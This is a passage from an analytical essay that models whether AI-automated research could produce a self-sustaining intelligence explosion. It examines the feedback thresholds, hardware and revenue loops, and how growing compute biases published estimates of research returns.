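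They also offer a way to calculate the return from spending. If laboratories divide their budgets sensibly, the gain in research effort per point equals γ × S. Here γ is how far greater capability can stand in for more copies, and S is the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. Older estimates put this γ between 0.15 and 0.3. To reach the 15% threshold, S would have to be at least half of research spending at the higher γ and all of it at the lower. No laboratory publishes S, but I expect it to be well below half, because inference was recently under 1% of OpenAI's research compute.

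In METR's note on the paper, two co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. Chan and colleagues judge that gains from automation haven't reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it. They seem right about the direction, but the figures of 9% and 15% are too uncertain to show how far away the threshold is.

### Growth spurts

A loop that passes the threshold can fall back below it, which produces the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

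One cause is that efficiency has a ceiling. If a kernel (a basic routine that runs on the chip) already works at 50% efficiency, AI can at most double its speed, however good the AI becomes.

The other cause is a component that AI isn't improving. In the earlier example of two equally costly processes, a 1% gain in the one that AI can improve initially raises overall efficiency by 0.5%. Once that process is ten times as efficient, a further 1% gain raises overall efficiency by only 0.09%. The feedback weakens by a factor of more than five even though AI is still improving the process at the same rate. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where it can check its work cheaply, such as in making models cheaper to run, and least in designing new architectures, where each test requires an expensive training run.

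A METR experiment may show such a stall on a small scale. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train quickly. METR estimated that each 1% of speed-up cost about $2,500 in human labour. The agents found their first improvements for much less, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of compute. The experiment covered one task, and the agents' results come from a single run, but it is direct evidence that buying more AI labour can stop producing much further progress quite early.

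The investment firm Paradigm has turned the paper's models into a web game, *RSI Simulator*. Based on the game, its makers think spurts are likely if compute stays a bottleneck. They chose the game's settings for teaching, so it illustrates the mechanism but adds no evidence for it.

Growing compute can restart a stalled burst of software progress in two ways. If experiments are the bottleneck, more chips allow more of them, but progress then depends on the chip supply and is no longer self-sustaining. If the obstacle is a kind of work that AI can't do, a larger training run might produce a model that can, and the loop could resume and sustain itself.

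### Sustaining, triggering and hastening

Anthropic writes that, "given enough compute", the present trend points to AI that designs its own successor. Such a claim could mean that compute growth sustains an acceleration, triggers one that would never otherwise have begun, or hastens one that was coming anyway. We can distinguish these by supposing that a laboratory reaches its threshold and its chip supply stops growing the next day.

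If r is below 1 in the standard equation, growing compute can sustain software growth but can't start a loop that continues without it. In the earlier r = 0.8 example, where AI does all the research, the software growth rate rises from 1.1 to 2.9 a year over three years of chip growth, but it never reaches a threshold beyond which it sustains itself. If the number of chips stops growing after those three years, the software growth rate starts falling immediately and halves in about 21 months.

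If r is above 1 and stays there, compute growth brings self-sustaining acceleration sooner but isn't needed to start it, since even a slowing software effort eventually takes s past 0.83. In the mixed workforce at r = 1.2, if the chips are frozen the day after s passes that threshold, software is growing at about 1.2 a year and the rate keeps rising. It rises slowly at first, taking more than three years to double, whereas with continued chip growth the equation would reach infinity in about two years. Freezing the chips a day before the threshold would delay reaching it by about a day. In practice chip growth matters more than it does in the equation, because without it a laboratory whose progress had been slowing for ten years might well have given up before reaching the threshold.

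Growing compute truly triggers the loop only if something would otherwise run out before the laboratory reaches the threshold. This can happen in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, where r falls with each doubling of software and reaches zero at a ceiling. Suppose the mixed workforce has the same falling r, which starts at 1.3, with the ceiling ten orders of magnitude above the starting level of software. AI again starts at a tenth of research effort. If compute stays fixed, AI's share of research effort, s, rises only as software improves, while r falls. Their product peaks at 0.96, when software is about 150 times better than at the start, so the loop never sustains itself.

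If chips grow 2.5-fold a year, chips and software have each improved about sevenfold after a little over two years. AI's share, s, is then 0.84 and r is still 1.19, so r × s is just above 1. If chip growth stops at that point, software progress keeps accelerating until software is about 180 times better than at the start. Then r × s drops below 1 and progress slows. In this case, compute growth starts a self-sustaining but temporary acceleration that could not have happened without it.

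How often this would matter depends on the starting value of r. In this example, r must start above about 1.35 to reach the threshold with fixed compute, but only above about 1.19 with growing compute. Under Davidson and Houlden's distribution for r, compute growth therefore raises the chance of a self-sustaining acceleration from about 44% to about 50%. These figures are only a rough guide because the distribution describes research that AI has fully automated. If r starts just above 1.19, the acceleration would be brief.

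## When compute growth is itself part of a feedback loop

Better AI can speed up compute growth, which the analysis so far has treated as independent of AI progress. AI can design better chips, AI and robots can make more of them, and AI companies can spend their revenue on more compute. In each case, the growth rate of compute, g_K, depends on how capable AI already is. Because g_K can therefore keep rising, compute can add to acceleration in a way that steady growth cannot.

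### How better AI leads to more chips

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) describes two loops that run through hardware. The chip technology loop starts when AI takes over research and design at companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them. Factories need months to adopt the new technology and many more months to print a useful stock of chips. Cloud companies then install the chips, and laboratories train new models on them, which takes about three months. Those models design the next generation of chips. A few improvements take less time, such as a new Nvidia design that existing factories can print without a refit.

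In the chip production loop, robots mine the raw materials, transport them, and build and run the factories. More chips make it possible to train better AI, which designs better robots, which build more factories. This loop is the slowest because a chip factory takes years to build.

The revenue loop can run without automated chipmaking. A better model wins customers, the laboratory uses the income to rent more computing power, and cloud companies order more chips to meet the demand. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware. The lag between earning revenue and getting more computing power depends on where the extra chips come from. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes how Anthropic rented an entire data centre from its competitor xAI, with computing power equal to about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Such a deal avoids the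 wait for new chips but doesn't add to the world's supply.

### Three kinds of explosion

Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, then chip technology, then chip production. Software research is entirely virtual, and laboratories can generate the data for automating it themselves. Much of the knowledge in chipmaking passes from master to apprentice at other companies, and testing it requires physical experiments. Chip production also needs advanced robots. Loops that have already started keep running as new ones join them, which gives three kinds of explosion:

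| Explosion | Loops it needs | Slowest step | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | Training a model (months) | about 50% | about 12 factors of ten |
| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | Refitting factories and printing chips (many months) | about 75% | about 18 factors of ten |
| Full-stack | All three | Building factories (years) | about 90% | about 23 factors of ten |

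On its own, the chip technology loop has about a 65% chance of accelerating, and the production loop about 80%. All these figures are very rough and leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

The odds depend on how many times output doubles each time inputs double. For software, Davidson and his colleagues use the central estimate of 1.2 from Forethought's simulation. For chips, they estimate that each doubling of all hardware research inputs has historically brought about five doublings of computing power per dollar. That number is lower if they count only the thinking, which AI would supply, and it falls as hardware gets closer to physical limits, but they still expect it to be above 1.

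If the doubts about software and chip technology were independent, the chance that at least one of the two loops could accelerate on its own would be about 83%. The lower estimate of 75% for the two loops combined implies that whatever weakened one would probably weaken the other.

The estimates of room for growth come from comparisons with physical limits. If the first AI as capable as a top human expert takes 10^29 operations to train, that is about 100,000 times as many as a person's learning takes. The software estimate adds a guess that efficiency could improve another 10 million times beyond the brain's. Chips could improve about a hundredfold within the current paradigm and about a millionfold before reaching Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that ordinary computing must use. Energy captured on Earth would allow about 100,000 times today's chip production, and capturing all the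 Sun's output would allow another billionfold increase.

Forethought thinks an intelligence explosion could start slowly and still be large, because hardware adds so much room for growth. In one scenario it finds plausible, feedback from software and chip technology is too weak to accelerate progress on its own. A full-stack explosion begins at roughly the pace of 2020 to 2024, then speeds up until effective compute doubles in months or less. In another, software quickly improves about a thousandfold and then slows, and the hardware feedback loops drive further growth later.

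### How weak loops combine

Two loops that are each too weak to accelerate can do so together. Suppose AI does all the research on software, A, and on chip quality, H, while the number of chips stays fixed. Research effort in both fields is proportional to A × H. Each doubling of effort eventually brings r_A doublings of software and r_H doublings of chip quality, and these raise effort by r_A + r_H further doublings. Progress therefore accelerates if

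r_A + r_H > 1

If r_A is 0.5 for software and r_H is 0.6 for chip technology, neither loop can sustain an explosion by itself, but their sum is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1. Chip production can add a third term. Twice as many robots and factories can build chips twice as fast, so r for production is about 1, and any positive return to software or chip technology takes the total above 1. Scarce raw materials could lower the production term, though Forethought notes that innovation has historically more than made up for scarcity.

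A field's term counts only if AI does the work in that field. Decades of strong returns to hardware research produced no explosion because people did that research.

Better AI might also help chip designers less than it helps software researchers, so a more general test is useful. Cunningham and colleagues take theirs from a 2026 working paper by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek on feedback loops in innovation networks. For every pair of quantities that can grow, the test asks how much faster one grows when the level of the other rises by 1%. The answers form a square matrix, M, and progress accelerates if its dominant eigenvalue, ρ(M), is above 1. For the example with r_A = 0.5 and r_H = 0.6, taking λ = 1 in both fields, the matrix is:

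| | 1% more software efficiency | 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of software progress | 0% | +1% |
| Speed of chip progress | +1% | +0.33% |

The zero appears because better software supplies more researchers but also makes the next ideas harder to find, and at these values the two effects cancel.

The dominant eigenvalue here is 1.18. If software improves by 1% and chip quality by 1.18%, software progress becomes 1.18% faster and chip progress 1.39% faster. Each speed rises 1.18 times as much as the corresponding level, so both growth rates go up. If r_H were 0.4, the eigenvalue would be 0.78 and growth would fade.

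### The revenue loop

Cunningham and colleagues apply this test to a model in which AI also earns money. They write Y for economic output, which can mean a whole country's GDP or the revenue of one AI company. A 1% rise in Y makes a company add compute and data 1% faster. Progress then accelerates if three terms add up to more than 1:

| Path | Term |
|---|---|
| Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms | ε(Ȧ,C) · ε(C,A) / β |
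| More capable AI earns more, which pays for training compute and data that make it more capable | ε(Y,C) · [ε(C,T) + ε(C,D)] |
| Better algorithms make AI more capable, which earns more and pays for experiments and AI researchers that find better algorithms | ε(C,A) · ε(Y,C) · [ε(Ȧ,E) + ε(Ȧ,K)] / β |

The ε terms are elasticities, as before. D is data, E is compute for experiments, and K in this table covers only the chips that run AI researchers. If AI earned nothing, ε(Y,C) would be zero and only the core software loop would remain.

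The path through training compute and data does not involve algorithms at all. Leave data aside, hold algorithms fixed, and suppose revenue is proportional to T^φ, where φ = ε(Y,C) · ε(C,T). If the company spends a constant share of revenue on compute,

dT/dt = constant × T^φ

This equation has the same form as the software equation with hardware held fixed. At φ = 1.2, each doubling of training compute takes 13% less time than the last, even if AI does no research. At φ = 0.8, each doubling takes 15% more time than the last. A revenue loop can therefore accelerate by itself if a model trained with twice the compute earns more than twice as much.

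Cunningham and colleagues leave measuring this condition to future work, but other figures in their paper allow a crude estimate. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, while training compute has grown four- to fivefold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. If revenue depended only on the product of compute and efficiency, a 1% rise in that product would raise revenue by about 0.42%, far below the 1% that the revenue loop would need by itself.

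Their core loop had about 0.56 of the strength it needed, so the two terms sum to roughly 0.98. If r = 1, as in their calibration, and compute accounts for two thirds of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill guess, the path through research compute adds another 0.28. The total is then about 1.26, which is above the threshold of 1.

This sum is too rough to establish that AI progress is already accelerating by itself. The 0.42 includes revenue that came from more people trying AI, not from better models, and the 0.56 depends on the fourfold productivity gain that staff reported. If AI had only doubled productivity, the total would be 0.98. The sum does show that the economic terms may be as large as the software term, so a core loop that is too weak to accelerate by itself could still be part of a system that accelerates overall.

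### Strong returns and slow loops

Defenders of the accounting argument say that chips could drive an explosion only by growing superexponentially, which they consider a much stronger requirement than a software explosion. But Forethought estimates better odds for feedback loops that include hardware than for those that don't. The two sides disagree partly because they are talking about different things.

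The hardware loops look strong on returns, since five doublings of output per doubling of input leaves much more margin than 1.2. Hardware also does not have to accelerate alone. In the example with r_A = 0.5 and r_H = 0.6, neither field would grow superexponentially by itself, but both accelerate once they are connected.

The hardware loops require more of AI than the software loop does, though. A few companies do software research, and their staff mostly work at computers. To close the full-stack loop, AI and robots would have to do every job in the supply chain, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly.

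Hardware also takes much longer to respond. Suppose a software loop has weak returns and is fizzling, so each doubling takes 5% longer than the last, but the first takes only three months. Suppose also that a chip production loop has strong returns and is exploding, so each doubling takes 60% as long as the last, but the first takes three years.

| Time since both loops began | Software doublings | Production doublings |
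|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 6.9 | fewer than 1 |
| 5 years | 14.2 | 2.2 |
| 7 years | 17.9 | 5.3 |
| 7.5 years | 18.8 | infinite |

The fizzling loop stays ahead of the production loop until the last month. Even this comparison overstates the production loop's growth, because its doubling times can keep shrinking only if factories take less and less time to build.

Accelerating compute is therefore the harder requirement in that AI has to be able to do more and the loop takes longer, but it does not require stronger returns. The hardware loops mostly don't matter for the risk of a sudden explosion within a year, but over a decade or more they may be the most likely source of acceleration.

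A hardware feedback loop can also keep software accelerating when r is below 1. If the chip stock grows at a constant rate g_K, software's growth rate levels off at r · g_K / (1 − r). If better AI keeps raising g_K, that limit rises too. Under Eth and Davidson's definition, this would not be a software intelligence explosion, because the acceleration would end if the chip stock stopped growing.

### Where today's compute growth comes from

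Compute growth is outside the loop if it would continue at the same pace without AI progress. The revenue loop makes that doubtful. Take a laboratory that spends a fixed share of its revenue on compute, with the 0.42 estimated above. Epoch AI puts the historical improvement in AI chips' cost-effectiveness at about 30% a year, a growth rate of 0.26. The laboratory's compute then settles at

g_K = (0.42 · g_A + 0.26) / (1 − 0.42)

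In this laboratory, compute grows about 3.5-fold a year if software improves threefold a year, but only about 1.6-fold if software stops improving. Software progress therefore accounts for nearly two thirds of compute's exponential growth rate, even though compute would look like an outside input because it grows at a steady rate.

Anthropic's revenue may be close to covering its costs. Its annualised revenue was approaching $45 billion by May 2026, and it spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Across the industry, revenue covers a much smaller share of spending. Dubach estimated in *AI Capex Arms Race* in the spring of 2026 that direct AI revenue covered roughly 15% of capital spending on AI, though fast-growing sales have probably raised that share since.

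Investors and older businesses supply most of the rest. Dwarkesh Patel pointed out in his podcast episode *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that OpenAI's $110 billion fundraising and Anthropic's $30 billion would each cover the company's compute bill for the year. Cloud companies long paid for data centres out of their own earnings, much of which come from advertising, retail and other services. But in June 2026 Epoch AI estimated that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing about 70% a year, against 23% for the cash their operations generate, and would overtake that cash around the third quarter. Amazon had $1.2 billion left over after capital spending in the year to March, down from about $26 billion a year earlier (The Next Web, 2026). The Decoder reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, and that Amazon and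 Nvidia sold bonds.

Borrowed money lets compute grow faster than current revenue allows, but that growth still depends on AI's success because lenders and shareholders are paying for the AI they expect. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by reading Y as a laboratory's whole budget, including money raised from investors, so better models increase Y before they bring in customers. If models stopped improving, investors would probably stop providing that money. Compute growth is therefore already partly inside a feedback loop. The extent depends on how investors react to AI progress, which nobody has measured.

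Supply limits weaken the loop. The model assumes that a growing company can buy more chips without much effect on their price. But the cost of renting an H100 rose about 30% between November 2025 and the spring of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*, so a dollar rented about 23% less computing power. Hardware makers had invested too little to keep up with demand, and local opposition and lawsuits had blocked or delayed $156 billion worth of American data centres in 2025. Epoch AI found that advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited AI chip production that year. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects ASML's lithography machines to be the main limit by 2030. While factories are full, extra revenue mostly affects who gets the chips rather than how many are made.

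### A falling growth rate

Epoch AI estimated in *Data Insights* in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024, or 2.5-fold growth a year. In 2023 it had grown roughly sixfold. Epoch AI also found some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

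These figures are for sales, and the stock of chips takes time to follow them. Epoch estimates that the stock grew about threefold in 2025 and 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. The two estimates use different measures of computing power, but the slower growth in sales would bring the stock's growth down toward 2.5-fold a year.

The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, which suggests that the supply of AI researchers could grow faster than raw operations per second. Much of this growth came from one change of chip generation. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a report on Epoch's analysis by the Russian technology site iXBT, Nvidia's GB300 chip has eight times the agent capacity of the older H200, while the next generation, the VR200, should bring only about a 2.2-fold gain. In a check on a real model, the GB300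 delivered about half its calculated throughput.

Some of the early growth could happen only once. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026) attributes part of the thousandfold rise in AI computing capacity since the start of 2022 to factories that already made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to AI. Individual laboratories also grow by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's tripled, they would use about 80% within five years and then have to slow down.

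Forecasts often ignore this. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, extend a nine-month doubling time to the end of 2028 to project about 200 million AI chips, ten times the number in summer 2026. If the growth rate instead fell by a quarter each year, the increase over the same period would be about fivefold. If that decline continued indefinitely, the total increase would never exceed about 24-fold.

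A falling g_K makes the term dg_K/dt negative, so effective compute speeds up only if software accelerates by more than chips slow down. It also lowers the ceiling on software's growth rate when r is below 1. At r = 0.8, the ceiling is 7.2 a year if chips grow sixfold a year and 3.7 if they grow 2.5-fold, and it approaches zero as chip growth does. At r = 1 and λ = 1, software's growth rate would rise at most 24-fold on the declining path, but without limit if chip growth stayed steady.

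Growing compute seemed to matter most in the cases that need it for longest. At r = 1.01 with a slow start, the early explosion takes 4.9 years of 2.5-fold annual growth in chips. With chips becoming 30% more cost-effective each year, sales can grow 2.5-fold only if spending almost doubles annually. Annual spending would rise from about $1 trillion, almost 1% of world output, to about $25 trillion after 4.9 years. Epoch AI concludes that even a few years of growth near that pace would be feasible only if AI began to speed up the whole economy dramatically, in which case compute growth would depend on AI progress.

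## Inferring the frozen-compute case from a record of growing compute

A weak software loop would need years of chip growth that may prove too expensive, so it matters how strong the loop would be without that growth. Its strength depends on r, and every estimate of r comes from years in which chips, researchers and software all grew together. Eth and Davidson think that growing hardware raises the odds of an explosion, but they also warn that past hardware growth may have produced much of the software progress from which they calculate r. If so, r would fall once chip growth stopped, and an analysis that freezes compute but keeps the historical r would overstate the odds of a self-sustaining loop.

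### How compute growth gets into the estimate

Analysts calculate r by dividing the growth rate of software by that of research effort. Tadepalli, for example, divides the growth rate of efficiency, 0.92 a year, by that of staff at the leading laboratories, 0.86 a year, and gets 1.07.

Staff numbers leave out experiments. Suppose research effort combines compute for experiments, C, and labour, L, in the Cobb-Douglas form C^γ · L^(1−γ). Software then grows at

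g_A = r · [γ · g_C + (1−γ) · g_L]

Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI are about two thirds for γ, 1.3 a year for compute growth and 0.85 a year for staff growth. If the true r is 0.8, software grows at 0.92 a year. An analyst who divides that by staff growth alone estimates r at 1.08 and concludes that the loop could just about sustain itself.

If physical compute is frozen, the correction is larger, because the loop then accelerates only if (1−γ) · r exceeds 1. In the example, that product is 0.27, about a quarter of what acceleration requires, even though the loop appears to be slightly over the threshold.

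The estimate of r also depends heavily on which research inputs are counted. Tadepalli reports that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow about 23% a year, and dividing 0.92 by that rate would give an r of 4.4. Counting the laboratories' experimental compute along with their staff would give 0.8.

Growing compute can also inflate measured software progress. Some algorithms give larger gains in larger models, so old ideas of this kind become more valuable as training runs grow. Eth and Davidson add that each new scale may have offered easy discoveries that nobody had looked for. If the chip stock stopped growing, there would be no new scales to explore, and ideas might become harder to find more quickly than in the past.

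### The published estimates

Most estimates use the number of researchers or published papers in a field as a proxy for research effort. Ho and Whitfill counted papers on computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They had only one average growth rate for software in each field, so they had to assume steady progress. Computer chess has better data because chess programs have ratings for every year, which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho used in 2024.

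| Estimate | How it was made | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho: computer chess | Yearly ratings of chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Epoch AI's earlier figure for computer vision | Training efficiency against number of researchers | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Eth and Davidson: algorithms in general | 28% yearly gain in efficiency against 7% growth in programmers and graduates | about 4 | – |
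| Eth and Davidson: AI software overall | Judgement, from several fields | – | 1–4 |
| The same, with hardware held constant | Judgement | – | 0.5–2 |
| Ho and Whitfill: language models | Training efficiency against papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill: computer vision | Training efficiency against papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill: OpenAI | Training efficiency against staff and compute | 0.96 | – |
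| Tadepalli: efficiency | Pooled efficiency estimates against laboratory staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Epoch AI's central estimates for three other problems were 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. These estimates are weaker evidence about frontier AI.

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1, and its input data are weak. Counts of language papers miss ideas from other fields, such as the transformer's residual connections, which came largely from computer vision. Counts at a single laboratory also miss academic work. Ho and Whitfill think academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than laboratory staff and compute. If so, including them would lower the estimated growth of research effort and raise the estimate of r.

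Eth and Davidson halve their range to allow for constant hardware, but they give no calculation for this. On a log scale, the halved range is centred exactly on the threshold of 1. It honestly reflects how little they know, but it doesn't show whether the true value is above or below 1.

### Dividing by three

Ho and Whitfill's calculation rests on their figure of two thirds for γ. They base it on compute's share of the research budget, because a firm that spends well should spend on each input in proportion to what that input adds. In 2024, OpenAI budgeted about $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, so compute's share was 59%. Counting only research staff, including their equity, and using a wider definition of research together raise the share to about 75%. Two thirds is the midpoint of these two estimates.

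Research effort at OpenAI grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15 a year. Software grew at about 1.1 a year, so r is 1.1 / 1.15, or about 0.96. With chips frozen, only the labour third of research effort can respond to better AI, which gives 0.33 × 0.96 = 0.32.

Ho and Whitfill conclude that the adjustment puts all their estimates below 1. This is true of the central values, but the top of the language-model range falls only from 3.21 to 1.07. The central language-model estimate would stay above 1 only if compute made up less than 47% of research spending, well under their lowest guess. Even if software improved tenfold a year, which is one estimate for the whole process of building a model, r would be 2.0 and the adjusted figure 0.66. Reaching 1 would take roughly 33-fold improvement a year.

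A spending share equals γ only if laboratories can buy as much of each input as they want at the going price. During a chip shortage they can't, so an extra chip adds more value than it costs and γ is higher than the spending share. That would make the cut larger than threefold.

The Cobb-Douglas form falls between the two results that Whitfill and Wu got from their data. If researchers can readily replace experiments, no cut is needed in the long run, and if they can't, dividing by three is too small a cut. The arithmetic of the threefold cut is sound, but the available data haven't settled whether the Cobb-Douglas assumption holds.

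### Gains that appear only at scale

The numerator in these calculations usually comes from an estimate that language-model training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace that gain to particular inventions in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They took a small transformer, swapped one component at a time for its older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to match the original's performance.

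Most components each gave less than a twofold gain. All the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM, an earlier kind of language network, to the transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Including published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and models that use only some of their parameters for each token brings the total to about 76-fold, which leaves a gap of nearly 300-fold.

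To see whether scale could explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of various sizes, up to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at an easy performance target and 29-fold at a harder one. Newer components made almost no difference to this trend. Extending the trend to the compute of a notable 2023 model gives these gains:

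| Source of the gain | Gain at 2023 scale | Grows with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold | yes |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold | yes |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold | no |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | |

The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total, counted in doublings. Tadepalli quotes a total gain of 6,930-fold from the same study, including a factor of 2,700 that depends on scale. Those figures apparently come from an earlier version of the study, but both versions leave a factor of 2.6 for the other changes.

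The extrapolation is long, since the fitted trend starts at 10^16 operations and the 2023 models used over a million times as many. Few researchers have tuned LSTMs at large scale, so better settings might narrow the gap. Even if the difference between the two trends were a quarter larger or smaller, scale-dependent changes would still account for most of the gain. But Gundlach and colleagues didn't test different training data, and their record stops in 2023, before models trained to reason at length appeared.

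A laboratory whose compute stopped growing today would keep its large models and the full benefit of the transformer at that size. If its researchers found another invention as good, it would help immediately at the same size. The laboratory would lose the extra value that old inventions gain each year as training runs grow. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that 88% of software progress would have vanished on frozen chips.

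Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of baselines gives an idea of how much measured software progress can come from growing compute alone. A transformer of current design gains about 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs because compute grows, without any new ideas. Its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays constant at twofold, so progress measured against that baseline is zero. A measured rate of software progress therefore depends on which old algorithm the analyst compares with.

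A gain of 63% a year is a continuous growth rate of 0.49. Subtracting that from the 1.1 that Ho and Whitfill use would leave 0.61 and lower r for OpenAI from 0.96 to 0.53, before the division by three. The subtraction is crude because the two rates come from different methods and the transformer existed for only about half of the period. Still, it shows that the bias could be as large as the gap between most estimates and the threshold.

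Another kind of scale dependence affects discovery. Researchers with small budgets will throw away an algorithm that does nothing for small models or makes them worse. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes how a University of Chicago team sorted past inventions by whether they help small models. The team reviewed successive versions of well-documented model families, picked out the inventions that lasted, and tried several of them on a GPT-2 model cut down to 165 million parameters.

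Three inventions that help at every scale together gave a 3.5-fold gain: a way to keep the numbers inside a network in a stable range, a way to encode the position of words, and a faster routine for the transformer's central calculation. A fourth invention, which saves memory in that calculation, gave no gain at this size, though it became important in large models. Published gains from the transformer itself were 10- to 50-fold at large scale.

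Josephson guesses that scale-dependent inventions account for about 99% of the historical gain. His own numbers, a 50-fold gain from these inventions and 3.5-fold from the others, put the share at only about three quarters if gains are counted in doublings. The team sorted the inventions mostly by reading the literature, and it measured only how well models predict text, not what they can do after further training.

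Davidson replies to such findings that software progress didn't slow when full-scale experiments became scarce. Josephson answers that leading laboratories now count a test on a few hundred advanced chips as small beside a full training run, but that such a test is large enough to show which scale-dependent ideas work. This seems right, and it supports the case for a software explosion as much as it weakens it. A laboratory with a frozen stock of hundreds of thousands of chips could run a great many tests of that size. It would have too few only if its models kept growing or it had far more AI researchers than tests to give them.

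The Chinese company DeepSeek comes closest to being a large laboratory under a compute limit. Export controls restricted its access to the best chips, and the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million on better chips. So a developer can catch up using much less compute. But DeepSeek's supply was limited rather than frozen, and it could build on other companies' published ideas. Josephson also notes that DeepSeek's most valuable methods work best at scale.

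### Forecasts for slower compute growth

If software progress depends on growing compute, a slowdown in compute growth should slow AI progress by more than the loss of compute's direct contribution. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) calculates the size of this effect. In its model, METR's time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and only experimental compute improves algorithmic efficiency. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency then settles at r times that of experimental compute. If training and experiments keep constant shares of the chips, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of total compute, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon.

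They combined this with OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at about its old rate until around 2028 and then slows. In the resulting forecast, an AI system that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than on the simple trend. The delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them falls in the years when compute grows slowly.

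These dates are based on a time horizon that doubled every seven months. METR puts the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, so both the trend dates and the delayed ones are probably too late. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI systems can do months-long research projects by mid-2028, around when the projected slowdown begins.

Whitfill and colleagues also tested part of the model. The Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families each contain models of several sizes built with the same algorithms, so differences within a family should reflect training compute. In both families, the time horizon followed a similar trend, rising by about 37% for each doubling of compute. The trend flattened somewhat for the largest models. Allowing for that lengthens the forecast delays, from two years to seven for a one-week horizon.

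This test supports the link from training compute to capability. It does not test whether software progress would stall without more experiments, which the paper assumes. The paper states that its model rules out a software-only explosion from the outset and holds only until such an explosion begins, so the forecast is not evidence against one. The historical data can't provide that evidence either, because two quantities that both grew at steady rates would look the same whether compute or researchers drove algorithmic progress.

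With human researchers added as a second input, halving compute growth lowers horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, but this estimate still leaves out AI researchers, whose number could grow with software. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) predicts that limits on compute will slow the growth of time horizons only somewhat, and that more investment in algorithms will make up part of the difference.

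### Tadepalli's calibration

Tadepalli's model needs both an efficiency return and a capability return above 1. The efficiency return is the 1.07 calculated earlier. The capability return, which depends on how fast AI takes over the tasks left to people, is

r_C = k · s · g_h / [(1−τ) · g_R]

Here g_h is the growth of METR's time horizon (1.93 a year), s is the share of that growth due to software (0.46), g_R is the growth of research staff (0.86) and τ is the substitutability between tasks (0.61). The number k, about 1.31, describes how quickly research hours fall as tasks get longer. These values give an estimate of 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

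The capability return may be well below 3.45. The estimate of k comes from the 15 tasks in METR's set that took people longer than four hours. Including tasks of over one hour lowers k to 0.52 and the return to about 1.4. The software share s comes from Whitfill and colleagues, who attribute to software all growth in the horizon that compute doesn't explain. If some of that growth comes from old algorithms becoming more valuable on larger training runs, s is too high. With the other baseline values unchanged, though, s would have to fall from 0.46 to about 0.13 before the return dropped below 1.

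The efficiency return has much less room. Its numerator is a weighted average of four estimates:

| What it measures | Growth a year | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score on science questions | 1.17 | 1/2 |
| Fall in the compute needed to train language models | 0.99 | 1/6 |
| Fall in the compute needed to train image classifiers | 0.92 | 1/6 |
| Language-model gains that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | 1/6 |

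Dropping the last row would raise the efficiency return to 1.26, and using only that row would lower it to 0.10. Either choice is defensible, depending on what effect one expects a frozen chip stock to have. Tadepalli set the weights by judgement.

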